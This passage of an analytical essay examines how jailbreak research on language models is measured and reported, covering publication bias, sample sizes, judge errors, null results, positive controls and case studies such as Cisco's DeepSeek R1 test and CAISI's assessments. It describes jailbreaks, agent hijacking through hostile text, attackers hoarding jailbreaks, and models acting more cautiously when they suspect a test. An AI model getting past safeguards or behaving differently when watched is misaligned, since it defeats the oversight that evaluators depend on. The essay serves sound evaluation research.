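The essay contrasts jailbreak research with research on buffer overflows, a classic flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. After the original article explained how to exploit the flaw, the influential work found fundamentally different ways to exploit it or defend against it, and academics didn't write hundreds of papers on slight variations. Rando asks jailbreak researchers to do the same, by breaking systems whose developers claim they are robust or by studying new kinds of product such as agents. By that standard, a small change that gets around the patch for a known attack contributes little.

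Sampling error strengthens the complaint about five-point gains. Detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 85% with 80% power takes about 900 requests per attack if the samples are separate, more than any of the four common test sets contains. Even with paired results, a typical test on 50 or 100 requests would be too small.

Rando also argues, less convincingly, that GCG's slightly better successors added little, since researchers still test robustness with the original. Researchers may use the original out of habit, or to make their results comparable with earlier papers. GCG also failed on the newer models in the StrongREJECT tests, so relying on an old attack can make a new model look safer than it is.

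Rando also responds to objections from colleagues. Some said that researchers are poor judges of their own work and will usually decide that their own paper is worth writing. Rando agrees and suggests asking outsiders for advice early in a project. Colleagues also argued that incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that might lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but thinks the same people could do more good on other problems. The last objection is that models really are becoming harder to break. Rando replies that much of the improvement comes from closed commercial systems with many layers, and that every one of these systems has still been broken in some way.

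None of this measures how many jailbreak papers are redundant. Schulhoff goes further than Rando and calls almost all attack research useless outside the companies that build the models, but doesn't give a count either.

### The dispute over progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues extend the complaint from individual papers to the whole field. They argue that its problems are harder to define than they were for images, because "harmful" has no formal definition and an attacker may send any text. The problems are also harder to solve, since searching through possible texts is slow and human experts still find attacks that programs miss. Evaluation is harder too, because judges make mistakes and companies change their models without notice.

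The 2026 version, for ICML, a third major machine learning conference, makes a stronger claim. Its title is *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, and the 2025 abstract's warning that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress" has become a warning that it "may be failing" to do so.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well resist typical attacks better, but argue that the worst case has barely improved, because a determined attacker can still get harmful output from most models. An attack success rate is an average over requests, so it can fall while the worst case stays the same. They also discuss the view that layers of filters may be enough protection in practice, and reply that complicated, secret systems prevent the independent testing needed to check this.

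They propose that each paper should state which of two purposes it serves. If it exposes a danger in a real product, a convincing demonstration is enough, without an exact definition of harm. If it aims to advance scientific understanding, it should study a narrow, formally defined problem. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar case in another position paper. They argue that image researchers spent a decade chasing target metrics and neglected rigorous, standardised tests, which produced defences that only seemed to work. They want simpler objectives that researchers can measure and reproduce. Image researchers had a narrow, formally defined problem for ten years and didn't solve it, so a clear definition doesn't guarantee success, but it did let them find out that the defences had failed.

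Beyer and colleagues note the counterargument that machine learning has often advanced by optimizing for noisy, imperfect metrics, and that strict standards could slow useful work.

How far that counterargument applies to jailbreaks depends on the kind of error. Random error tends to cancel out over many papers, so a field can tolerate a lot of it. Selection always pushes published attack rates upwards, so averaging more papers doesn't remove its effect. ImageNet also had one fixed set of images with agreed labels, which made scores comparable. Jailbreak papers seldom share a test in this way, so the counterargument is much stronger for comparisons that use the same requests, judge and number of attempts.

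### Attacks that stay secret

The published record can also understate the danger. A criminal with a strong jailbreak may keep it secret, since using it gives the developer a chance to notice and block it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from 2026, models the decision. Let h be the number of months in which a secret jailbreak has a 50% chance of ceasing to work, and τ the number of months in which AI capabilities double. If each doubling adds one unit to what the attacker can gain, the expected value of waiting t months is

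2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more useful the model has become. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

t = h / ln 2 − τ

or no wait at all if this is negative. The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year is then worth keeping for about 13 months, which nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is less than three months, the attacker should use it immediately.

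The post offers no evidence on how long secret jailbreaks last or how many attackers save them. It also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers keep improving their safeguards. Academics, by contrast, have an incentive to disclose jailbreaks quickly, because a rival may publish first.

Publication bias can inflate a known attack's success rate and make the attack look stronger than it is. The same model may also be vulnerable to secret attacks that are stronger than any known one, but their existence wouldn't correct the inflated rate.

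### What conferences could change

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers to value other kinds of work. Under the 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, originality doesn't require a new method, and new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. Reviewers also consider whether a submission handles a difficult task better than previous work did, so a higher number can still help.

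In the same year, NeurIPS (2026) introduced a category for negative results in its main track. One of its model examples is a 2016 paper showing that the usual explanations couldn't account for how well neural networks handle data they weren't trained on. To qualify, a negative result must be surprising, matter to an important question and come with a deeper analysis of why it happened. A careful refutation of a famous claim about jailbreaks might qualify, but the category won't help most failed attacks get published. A new role-play attack with a 12% success rate, for example, wouldn't qualify even if its inventors had hoped for 60%, because nobody would be surprised.

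Checklists are easy to introduce, but a researcher can admit on one that a paper has no error bars and still publish it. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work that found ordinary peer review too slow and coarse to catch reproducibility failures reliably. The IEEE symposium prints a short statement from its committee with each accepted paper, listing the reasons for acceptance and any concerns the authors haven't resolved.

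Another of the symposium's rules may make replication harder. Authors who find a weakness in a product must tell the company before the review process ends. For the later 2026 deadline, that was about three months before the conference. The rule protects users, but the company may have blocked the attack by the time other researchers read about it.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want conferences to set up a track for refutations and critiques. Large machine learning conferences have no editors who can withdraw a flawed paper and no standard way to attach a correction. Critiques appear instead on social media or in less prominent publications. One critique of a well-known paper on adversarial images received 2% as many citations as the paper. The team doubts that better reviewing could prevent the errors, because reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks to review, and NeurIPS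 received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025.

They acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal, since few people have studied what happens to critiques. A separate track could also create its own bias. If reviewers preferred dramatic refutations, critics would have a reason to choose the judge or settings that made an old attack look worst. A team that repeated an attack and found it worked about as well as published would still have little to submit.

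Giving researchers credit for maintaining shared tools would help with those routine checks, because a common program for running attacks needs constant repair as models and software change. Universities and funders would have to count that work when hiring, which conferences can't arrange by themselves.

Registering designs in advance deals most directly with selection. Before the final test, a team would publicly record its requests, target model, settings, number of attempts and judge, and what result it would count as a success. It could still explore freely while developing the attack. The main difficulty is that jailbreak experiments are quick, so a team could run the test privately first and register it only if it liked the result. A third party could prevent this by withholding a set of requests until the design was registered, though someone would have to write new ones regularly.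 A registered report, in which a conference accepts the plan before the experiment, would suit downloadable models better than commercial ones, which might change or disappear during months of review.

Registration wouldn't require anyone to write a paper about a failed attack. But if the ten groups in the example had each registered a test and posted the result in a public list, readers would have seen all ten rates, including any that reached 62% by chance, and the average would have been about 50%.

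## What one working attack or one clean test proves

A researcher may publish one harmful response as proof that an attack works. This existence proof shows that the model can behave this way, while a success rate estimates how often it does so on a particular set of requests. A company may report that its testers found no harmful responses. How much this null result shows depends on how likely the test was to find a problem if there was one.

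### What a single success refutes

A claim that a model never gives harmful help covers every possible input, so one successful attack refutes it, even after 9,999 failures. Small test sets, favourable settings and selective publication distort success rates, but they don't weaken this refutation as long as the success is real.

Some developers don't claim full robustness, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls "probably impossible" for any AI model. The company makes the narrower claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A single successful attack on one kind of request doesn't refute that claim.

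Somebody has to read the response before it counts as proof that an attack can work, because even an automated judge that rarely makes mistakes will probably mark a few refusals as successes in a large test.

### Checking that the success is real

The reader needs the whole response, because a promising opening can be followed by nothing useful. The bomb-making answer from the Scots Gaelic study looked much less dangerous once another team had obtained full-length versions of it.

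Even a complete and detailed answer can be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a judge that splits a response into steps, searches the web for evidence on each step and checks that the steps are in a workable order. They applied it to samples of responses labelled as successes in four public test sets. In three of the four, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled responses.

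They also tested judges on 154 responses in which models gave a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. A judge with StrongREJECT's instructions counted 95.5% of these as successes. The new judge still counted 42.2%, so it isn't a substitute for an expert. But nobody checked each response separately, and some may have contained more accurate information than intended.

An incorrect answer can still be an existence proof, but of a less serious failure. Wu and colleagues distinguish a failure to refuse, which breaks the developer's policy even if the answer is useless, from a response that someone could follow to cause harm. False bomb-making instructions disprove the claim that a model always refuses such requests, but they don't show that it can help anyone build a bomb.

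Repeating the attack guards against mistakes in the record, such as a response saved under the wrong model's name. This can happen with Fable 5 because Anthropic's system passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so testers must check which model replied. Failed repeats don't disprove the original success, because a prompt that works on average once in 20 tries will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

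### A dispute over one working attack

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

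Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the technique produced these results but called it narrow. The company later reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2026), she described the result as "the model working as intended" for defensive work.

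The administration saw the same bypass as far more serious. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump adviser David Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, a more advanced Anthropic model that shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards.

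Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the responses in the Amazon report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have made the model do, which testers could find out only by trying the technique on tasks that weaker models can't do.

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that have already been shown to work. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. In one of the company's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The same behaviour would have been serious in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw, but would get the lowest grade today because every scanner detects it.

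### Weighing a test that finds nothing

A null result can be evidence that a model is safe, but it can't prove it. Downey gives the example of unicorns in *Absence of Evidence*. If they existed, explorers would have had a 99% chance of finding them by now, so the chance of finding none would be 1%. If they don't exist, the chance of finding none is 100%. The failure to find any is therefore 100 times as likely if there are no unicorns. This number is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two competing hypotheses. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither.

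Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, applied this reasoning to jailbreak tests in July 2026. Suppose a model gives no harmful response to any of 520 requests, the number in AdvBench. If its true harm rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%

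A model with a harm rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. A clean result on the largest test set Kaur considered, which has 2,100 questions, would lower the bound to 0.14%.

Whether 0.57% is reassuring depends on the harm rate people fear. Kaur compares a feared rate with half that rate, since a 50% reduction is a common claim in safety reports. If the feared rate is 1%, the chance of a clean test is 0.54%. At half that rate it is 7.4%. The likelihood ratio is

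(0.995 / 0.990)⁵²⁰ ≈ 13.7

in favour of the lower rate. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 93% sure of the lower one.

If the feared rate is 0.1%, the chance of a clean test is 59% at that rate and 77% at half of it. The ratio is only 1.3, so the same person should be about 56% sure that the rate is the lower one. Comparing the feared rate with a perfectly safe model barely helps, because the ratio is still only 1/0.59, or 1.7.

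A test needs more requests to detect rarer failures. These are Kaur's figures for the number of requests a clean test needs to favour half the feared failure rate over the full rate by a given ratio.

| Feared harm rate | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

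Kaur assumes that 100,000 requests is the most anyone could feasibly run. With that limit, a clean test can't reach even a ratio of 2 if the feared rate is below about 0.0014%. Some catastrophic kinds of misuse may have rates this low, though Kaur notes that their true rates are largely unknown. A laboratory with a larger budget could run more requests and test for somewhat lower rates.

This is easier than comparing two models. Kaur found the same test sets too small for that comparison at a harm rate of 1%.

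### When one failure weighs as much as none

If the test finds exactly one harmful response in 520, whether that counts against the model depends on how many failures people feared.

| Feared rate and alternative | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
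| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

If the failure rate is 1%, the test should find about five failures, and if it is 0.5%, two or three. Finding only one is mildly good news. At 0.1% or 0.05%, most tests would find none, so finding one failure favours 0.1% over 0.05%.

The two results carry equal weight at a feared rate of about

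ln 2 / 520 ≈ 0.133%

where a clean test favours the lower rate by 1.4 to 1 and a single failure favours the higher rate by the same amount. Above this point the clean test is stronger evidence, and below it the failure is.

Kaur says that a clean test outweighs a single reproduced failure at higher rates. That wording could mislead, because from about 0.27% upwards both results favour the lower rate, so they don't conflict. The comparison is also between two rates above zero. One verified failure disproves the claim that the model never gives a harmful response, whatever the sample size.

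### Requests outside the test

The 0.57% bound applies only to requests like those in the test. If the researchers sent the 520 requests in plain form, the bound doesn't cover attacks, and if they applied one attack, it doesn't cover others.

Kaur compared the test requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity in wording or meaning, the test requests resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. A comparison with requests from real attackers would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

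The bound also assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches only half, finding no harmful responses among 520 is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 1.15%. Some of the prompted judges described earlier missed far more than half.

### Attacks that break every model

An attack's success rate doesn't show how well the attack separates safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign (one complete attempt by a tester to break a model) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. A clean test with a fixed list of requests would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence when the feared harm rate is 0.1%.

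If the campaign succeeds against 90% of safe models as well as 90% of unsafe ones, its result can't help the tester tell them apart, because success is equally likely for both kinds.

| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Failed campaigns | Ratio in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 to 1 |

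These rates are invented to show the arithmetic. If a paper reports only the 90% success rate against a vulnerable model, readers can't tell which row applies.

A model can be safe, in the sense that its overall risk is acceptable, even if an attack breaks it 90% of the time. An attack can succeed often without obtaining anything dangerous, either because the judge is lenient or because the requests are for information that any model or search engine would provide. If the attack did obtain dangerous help, the model wouldn't be safe. The argument is a reason to check what an attack obtains, but it doesn't justify dismissing attacks that work on many models.

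### Testing the test on a breakable model

Medicine faces the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. A large trial that never asked patients about headaches can't rule out headaches as a side effect.

Jailbreak researchers can check how thorough a test was by using a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model they know to be breakable. If the attacks fail there too, the procedure is probably too weak for its failure on another model to mean much. If they succeed, researchers can use the success rate to estimate how often the procedure would expose an unsafe model. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models suitable as controls but almost never report this rate.

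The other number, how often the procedure succeeds against an acceptably safe model, is harder to measure because nobody can be sure which models are acceptably safe. Testers can assume a high value to be cautious. In the hypothetical case of 90% success against unsafe models, raising the assumed rate against safe ones from 10% to 50% would weaken the evidence of safety from one failed campaign, lowering the ratio from 9:1 to 5:1.

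A July 2026 comparison of four models includes a control of this kind. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI describes a program that combined known jailbreak techniques and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. The program looked for universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. It found hundreds against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

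The successes on Grok and Gemini show that the program works, so the null results on the other two models are stronger evidence than they would be alone. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either of them with its tools would cost more than $14,000, compared with $58 for one that works on Grok in every field tested. But the successes are an imperfect control, because a program that gets past weak safeguards may still miss flaws in strong ones. A better control would be a model with a known weakness and defences similar to the target's.

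FAR.AI says that its result is "not a certificate of safety", and many lesser failures could fall outside its definition of success. In June, before Fable 5 was suspended, the security vendor 0DIN tested the model with jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's null result, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without coming close to three quarters of a whole field.

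### Related requests and human testers

Near-duplicate requests make a clean test less informative, just as they make a success rate less precise. If the 520 requests were equivalent to only 52 independent ones, the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%, and the ratio of 13.7 to 1 at a feared rate of 1% would fall to 1.3 to 1. Real test sets aren't this repetitive, so they lose less information.

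When a human expert sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one after seeing the last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the prompts aren't independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. After ten failed campaigns, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one succeeds would still be about 26%.

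Anthropic reported that several groups had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. That is a serious effort, but hours are the wrong unit for the formula. A reader would need to know how many separate campaigns the testers ran and how often similar campaigns succeed against a model with a known flaw.

A few campaigns by skilled people can be better evidence than thousands of fixed prompts, because they are more likely to expose an unsafe model. Defences that researchers reported as strong have often failed once attackers adapted to them. In FAR.AI's tests, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models.

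### Models that recognise a test

A null result is also weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves more cautiously when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 downloadable models, points out that safety benchmarks assume models behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B, a downloadable model, to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when the reasoning mentioned a possible test of its abilities and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible test of its safety.

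These differences don't prove that suspicion causes refusal, because some prompts may both look more like tests and be more obviously harmful. When each prompt counted equally, the gap narrowed, with refusal rates of 38.8% when the model showed no suspicion and 73.6% when it suspected a safety test. The researchers also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning and found that the kind of test mentioned affected its refusals, but the paper describes the direction of this effect inconsistently. They chose the 55 prompts that raised the most suspicion, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary test sets.

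*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. But in one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous task anyway.

Suppose a model has a harm rate of 1% in ordinary use but only 0.1% in tests, and that a model half as dangerous shows the same tenfold drop. The less dangerous model would then be only 1.3 times as likely to produce a clean test on 520 requests, compared with the 13.7 times that Kaur's formula gives if testing has no effect. A positive control can hide this problem if the target model detects the test but the control model doesn't. A model that detects every test and always refuses would pass however many requests the test included. A harmful response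 still proves that the model can produce one, even if the model had identified the request as a possible test.

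## How much weight laboratories and governments should give the results

Governments and companies now cite attack success rates when they warn people against a model or argue that one is safe to release. Kaur writes that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as their main evidence for oversight decisions. NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI testing centre will support evaluations of models during federal procurement. A misleading attack success rate could therefore lose a company a contract or leave a dangerous model on sale.

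### What official guidance requires

Companies can sign an EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's law on general-purpose AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that under Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter, evaluations must demonstrate internal validity (the result is correct for the test conditions), external validity (it holds outside them) and reproducibility (it comes out the same when someone repeats the work). A success rate from one run, with an unchecked judge and an unnamed model version, would be unlikely to meet any of these requirements.

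The network, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU, gives more specific advice. It recommends that evaluators use a power analysis to judge whether a test set is large enough, and check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. But the document excludes red-team testing, even automated tests of refusal, and the interpretation of results. Its advice on sample size and automated scoring therefore doesn't formally cover jailbreak tests, although evaluators can still follow it.

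NIST published two relevant documents in early 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the first, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The second is about calculating uncertainty. NIST's *New Report* explains that a single percentage can stand for either how well a model does on the exact questions in a test or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error is valid for the wider population but too large for the exact test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on one test set without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions. A government that wants to know how a model will respond to criminals needs the estimate for the wider population. NIST's worked examples test knowledge and reasoning, not jailbreaking.

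The US accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement on companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the boards' reviews are also due in January. Until the standards appear, outsiders cannot tell whether auditors will have to examine sample sizes, judges or replication. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

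Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and so has a financial interest in the complaint, but an auditor who accepts a percentage from a laboratory without supporting detail would add little assurance.

Official testing programmes also have gaps. Kaur looked at several, including the UK AI Security Institute's model evaluations, and found that they focused more on whether safe behaviour carries over to new kinds of prompt than on whether the sample was large enough or resembled real use.

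### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Cisco published a test in which jailbreaks succeeded 100% of the time. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each, with the target models at temperature 0. They detected refusals automatically and had people verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

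ITPro lists six models in the comparison. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the rates for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism gives the rate for Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model received 50 requests, so the percentages correspond to these counts and intervals.

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
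|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

Because Cisco chose the requests at random from HarmBench, the intervals indicate how well the results should generalize to the rest of the benchmark, but not to the requests that real attackers make.

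If every model received the same 50 requests, readers can also make a paired comparison, which published totals rarely allow. The attack always succeeded on R1, so R1 did worse on every request that another model resisted and better on none. o1 resisted 37 requests and Claude resisted 32. If the models were equally vulnerable, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a billion tests. Llama resisted only two, and two differences would favor the same model half the time by chance. The data therefore don't show that R1 was weaker than Llama. They also don't show a difference between Claude and o1, because a lead of five requests wouldn't be statistically significant even if o1 resisted every request that Claude did.

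Results for individual categories of harm are even less reliable. The 50 requests covered six categories, or about eight requests each, so one response changes a category's rate by about 12 percentage points.

R1's 100% attack success rate depends on what the judge counted as a success. Cisco describes R1's responses as affirmative answers but doesn't explain how accurate or detailed they had to be. A judge that mainly detects refusals would exaggerate the gap between the models if o1 tended to refuse and R1 tended to give vague replies. But if R1's true rate had been as low as o1's measured rate, the judge and the people checking it would have had to accept about 37 useless answers without rejecting any. R1 almost certainly complied with most of the requests, but it is unknown how many of its answers would have helped a criminal.

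Cisco counted a request as a success if the program found any jailbreak for it, so the 100% is a best-of-K rate, and the article doesn't give K, the number of attempts per request. It also gives no rate for the plain requests, without a jailbreak. R1 might have answered many of them anyway, which would make the model look even less safe but the attack less impressive. A stronger attack might have broken o1 far more often and narrowed its gap with R1.

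Cisco's explanation for the result has much less support. Cisco suggests that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have compromised R1's safety. But o1 is also a reasoning model and had the lowest rate in the table, while Llama 3.1, which isn't one, did almost as badly as R1. DeepSeek may simply have done less safety training. Cisco also sells AI security products and recommends in the article that businesses buy third-party guardrails, which is a reason to be careful with its interpretation, though not to doubt its counts.

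### The US government's comparison

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a similar gap for R1-0528, a later version of R1. The model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, so it didn't exaggerate the gap by picking the weakest.

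The announcement doesn't give the number of requests or a confidence interval, but sampling error can't explain a gap of 86 points. A rate of 94% requires at least 16 requests, with 15 successes, and even then the exact confidence interval would be 70% to 99.8%. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the gap either, for the same reason as in Cisco's test. As before, a response isn't necessarily useful.

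The choice of attack is a more serious limitation. US developers may well have trained their models to resist a common technique. The 8% would then measure how well they had blocked it, and an attacker with a new technique might do much better. NIST concludes that DeepSeek's models are far more susceptible to jailbreaking in general, but a test of one technique can't establish that by itself.

Other tests make the broader conclusion more believable. Cisco had used an automated search on the original R1. In 2026 FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, depending on the subject. Three teams working at different times have found three DeepSeek models easy to jailbreak, and that agreement is better evidence than any single percentage.

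Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, went much further and said the evaluation "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The jailbreak figures come from one company's models and measure how easily a user can misuse a model on purpose. A business that relies on a model has more reason to worry about agent hijacking, in which hostile text in an email or document redirects a model working for someone else. CAISI tested that separately and found that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than US models to follow such instructions. According to MeriTalk, CAISI cautioned that the results were preliminary and not an endorsement of any model.

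Some of the reaction in Washington also generalised from DeepSeek to Chinese models as a whole. A comment in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the evaluation as confirming that Chinese models are "easier to subvert". Later government results are more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from another Chinese company refused most malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak, but answered sensitive biological questions more often than US models did.

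The GLM-5.2 assessment improves on the earlier comparison. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective one, so the result depends less on which technique a developer happened to block. CAISI also scored the detail in each response separately from compliance. The most effective jailbreak often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, much as StrongREJECT had found with other models.

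But the hacking test had only 30 requests. If a jailbreak succeeded on three of them, the exact interval would run from 2% to 27%. Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks also favours lucky ones. If each had a true success rate of 20% and their results were independent, the best would score about 36% on average. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking test by choosing each attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. The assessment doesn't describe doing the same for jailbreaks.

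CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers without additional filters, but tested the US models with their developers' filters on. The results therefore compare what a user gets by downloading a Chinese model with what a user gets by subscribing to a US one. They can't show which company did better at training its model to refuse. Someone who downloads a model can also remove its refusals entirely, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

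For anyone relying on success rates, the most useful finding came from a different test, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits for software flaws. It had refused most openly malicious requests, but did similar work when nobody stated a malicious purpose.

### What companies disclose

Company reports often omit the numbers needed for calculations like these. Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which developers of advanced models describe their safety tests, and found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. The Claude 2 result, four flagged prompts out of 328, includes both. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately.

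A percentage without its counts can be nearly impossible to interpret. A harm rate of 0.2% could mean one harmful response in 500 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 1.1%. It could also mean 20 in 10,000, with an interval from 0.12% to 0.31%. A regulator who would accept a rate of 0.5% but not 1% could approve a release based on the larger test but not the smaller one.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields in roughly six groups. A laboratory would complete it for each model and each kind of harm whenever it reports finding nothing.

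| Subject | What the laboratory would report |
|---|---|
| Procedure | The kind of harm, whether the prompts were fixed or adaptive, and whether one trial means a prompt or a whole campaign |
| Counts | Trials, harmful outcomes, responses per prompt, and how strongly related results were correlated |
| Uncertainty | An exact upper limit, a second limit that allows for correlation, and the smallest difference the test was designed to detect |
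| Sensitivity | How often the procedure exposes a model known to be unsafe, and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one |
| Coverage | How closely the prompts resemble real use, and results for reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks |
| Conclusion | The strongest claim the design can support, and the standard of evidence behind it |

The last group would change what companies write. Suppose a laboratory fears a harm rate of 0.01% and finds no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 requests. Kaur would have the laboratory state that the rate is probably below one in 174, instead of reporting no harmful outputs. Readers could then see that this upper limit is more than 50 times the feared rate.

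Kaur argues that laboratories already have all the information the template requires. They do have the counts, and reporting them would be the largest improvement and take almost no effort. But they probably don't have some of the other information, such as how often an attack succeeds against an acceptably safe model or how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

The template's formula for effective sample size divides the number of trials by a factor based on responses per prompt. This is correct if each response counts as a trial. But under the template, laboratories can also count each prompt as a trial, and the formula would then understate their effective sample size.

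### Grading evidence by the type of claim

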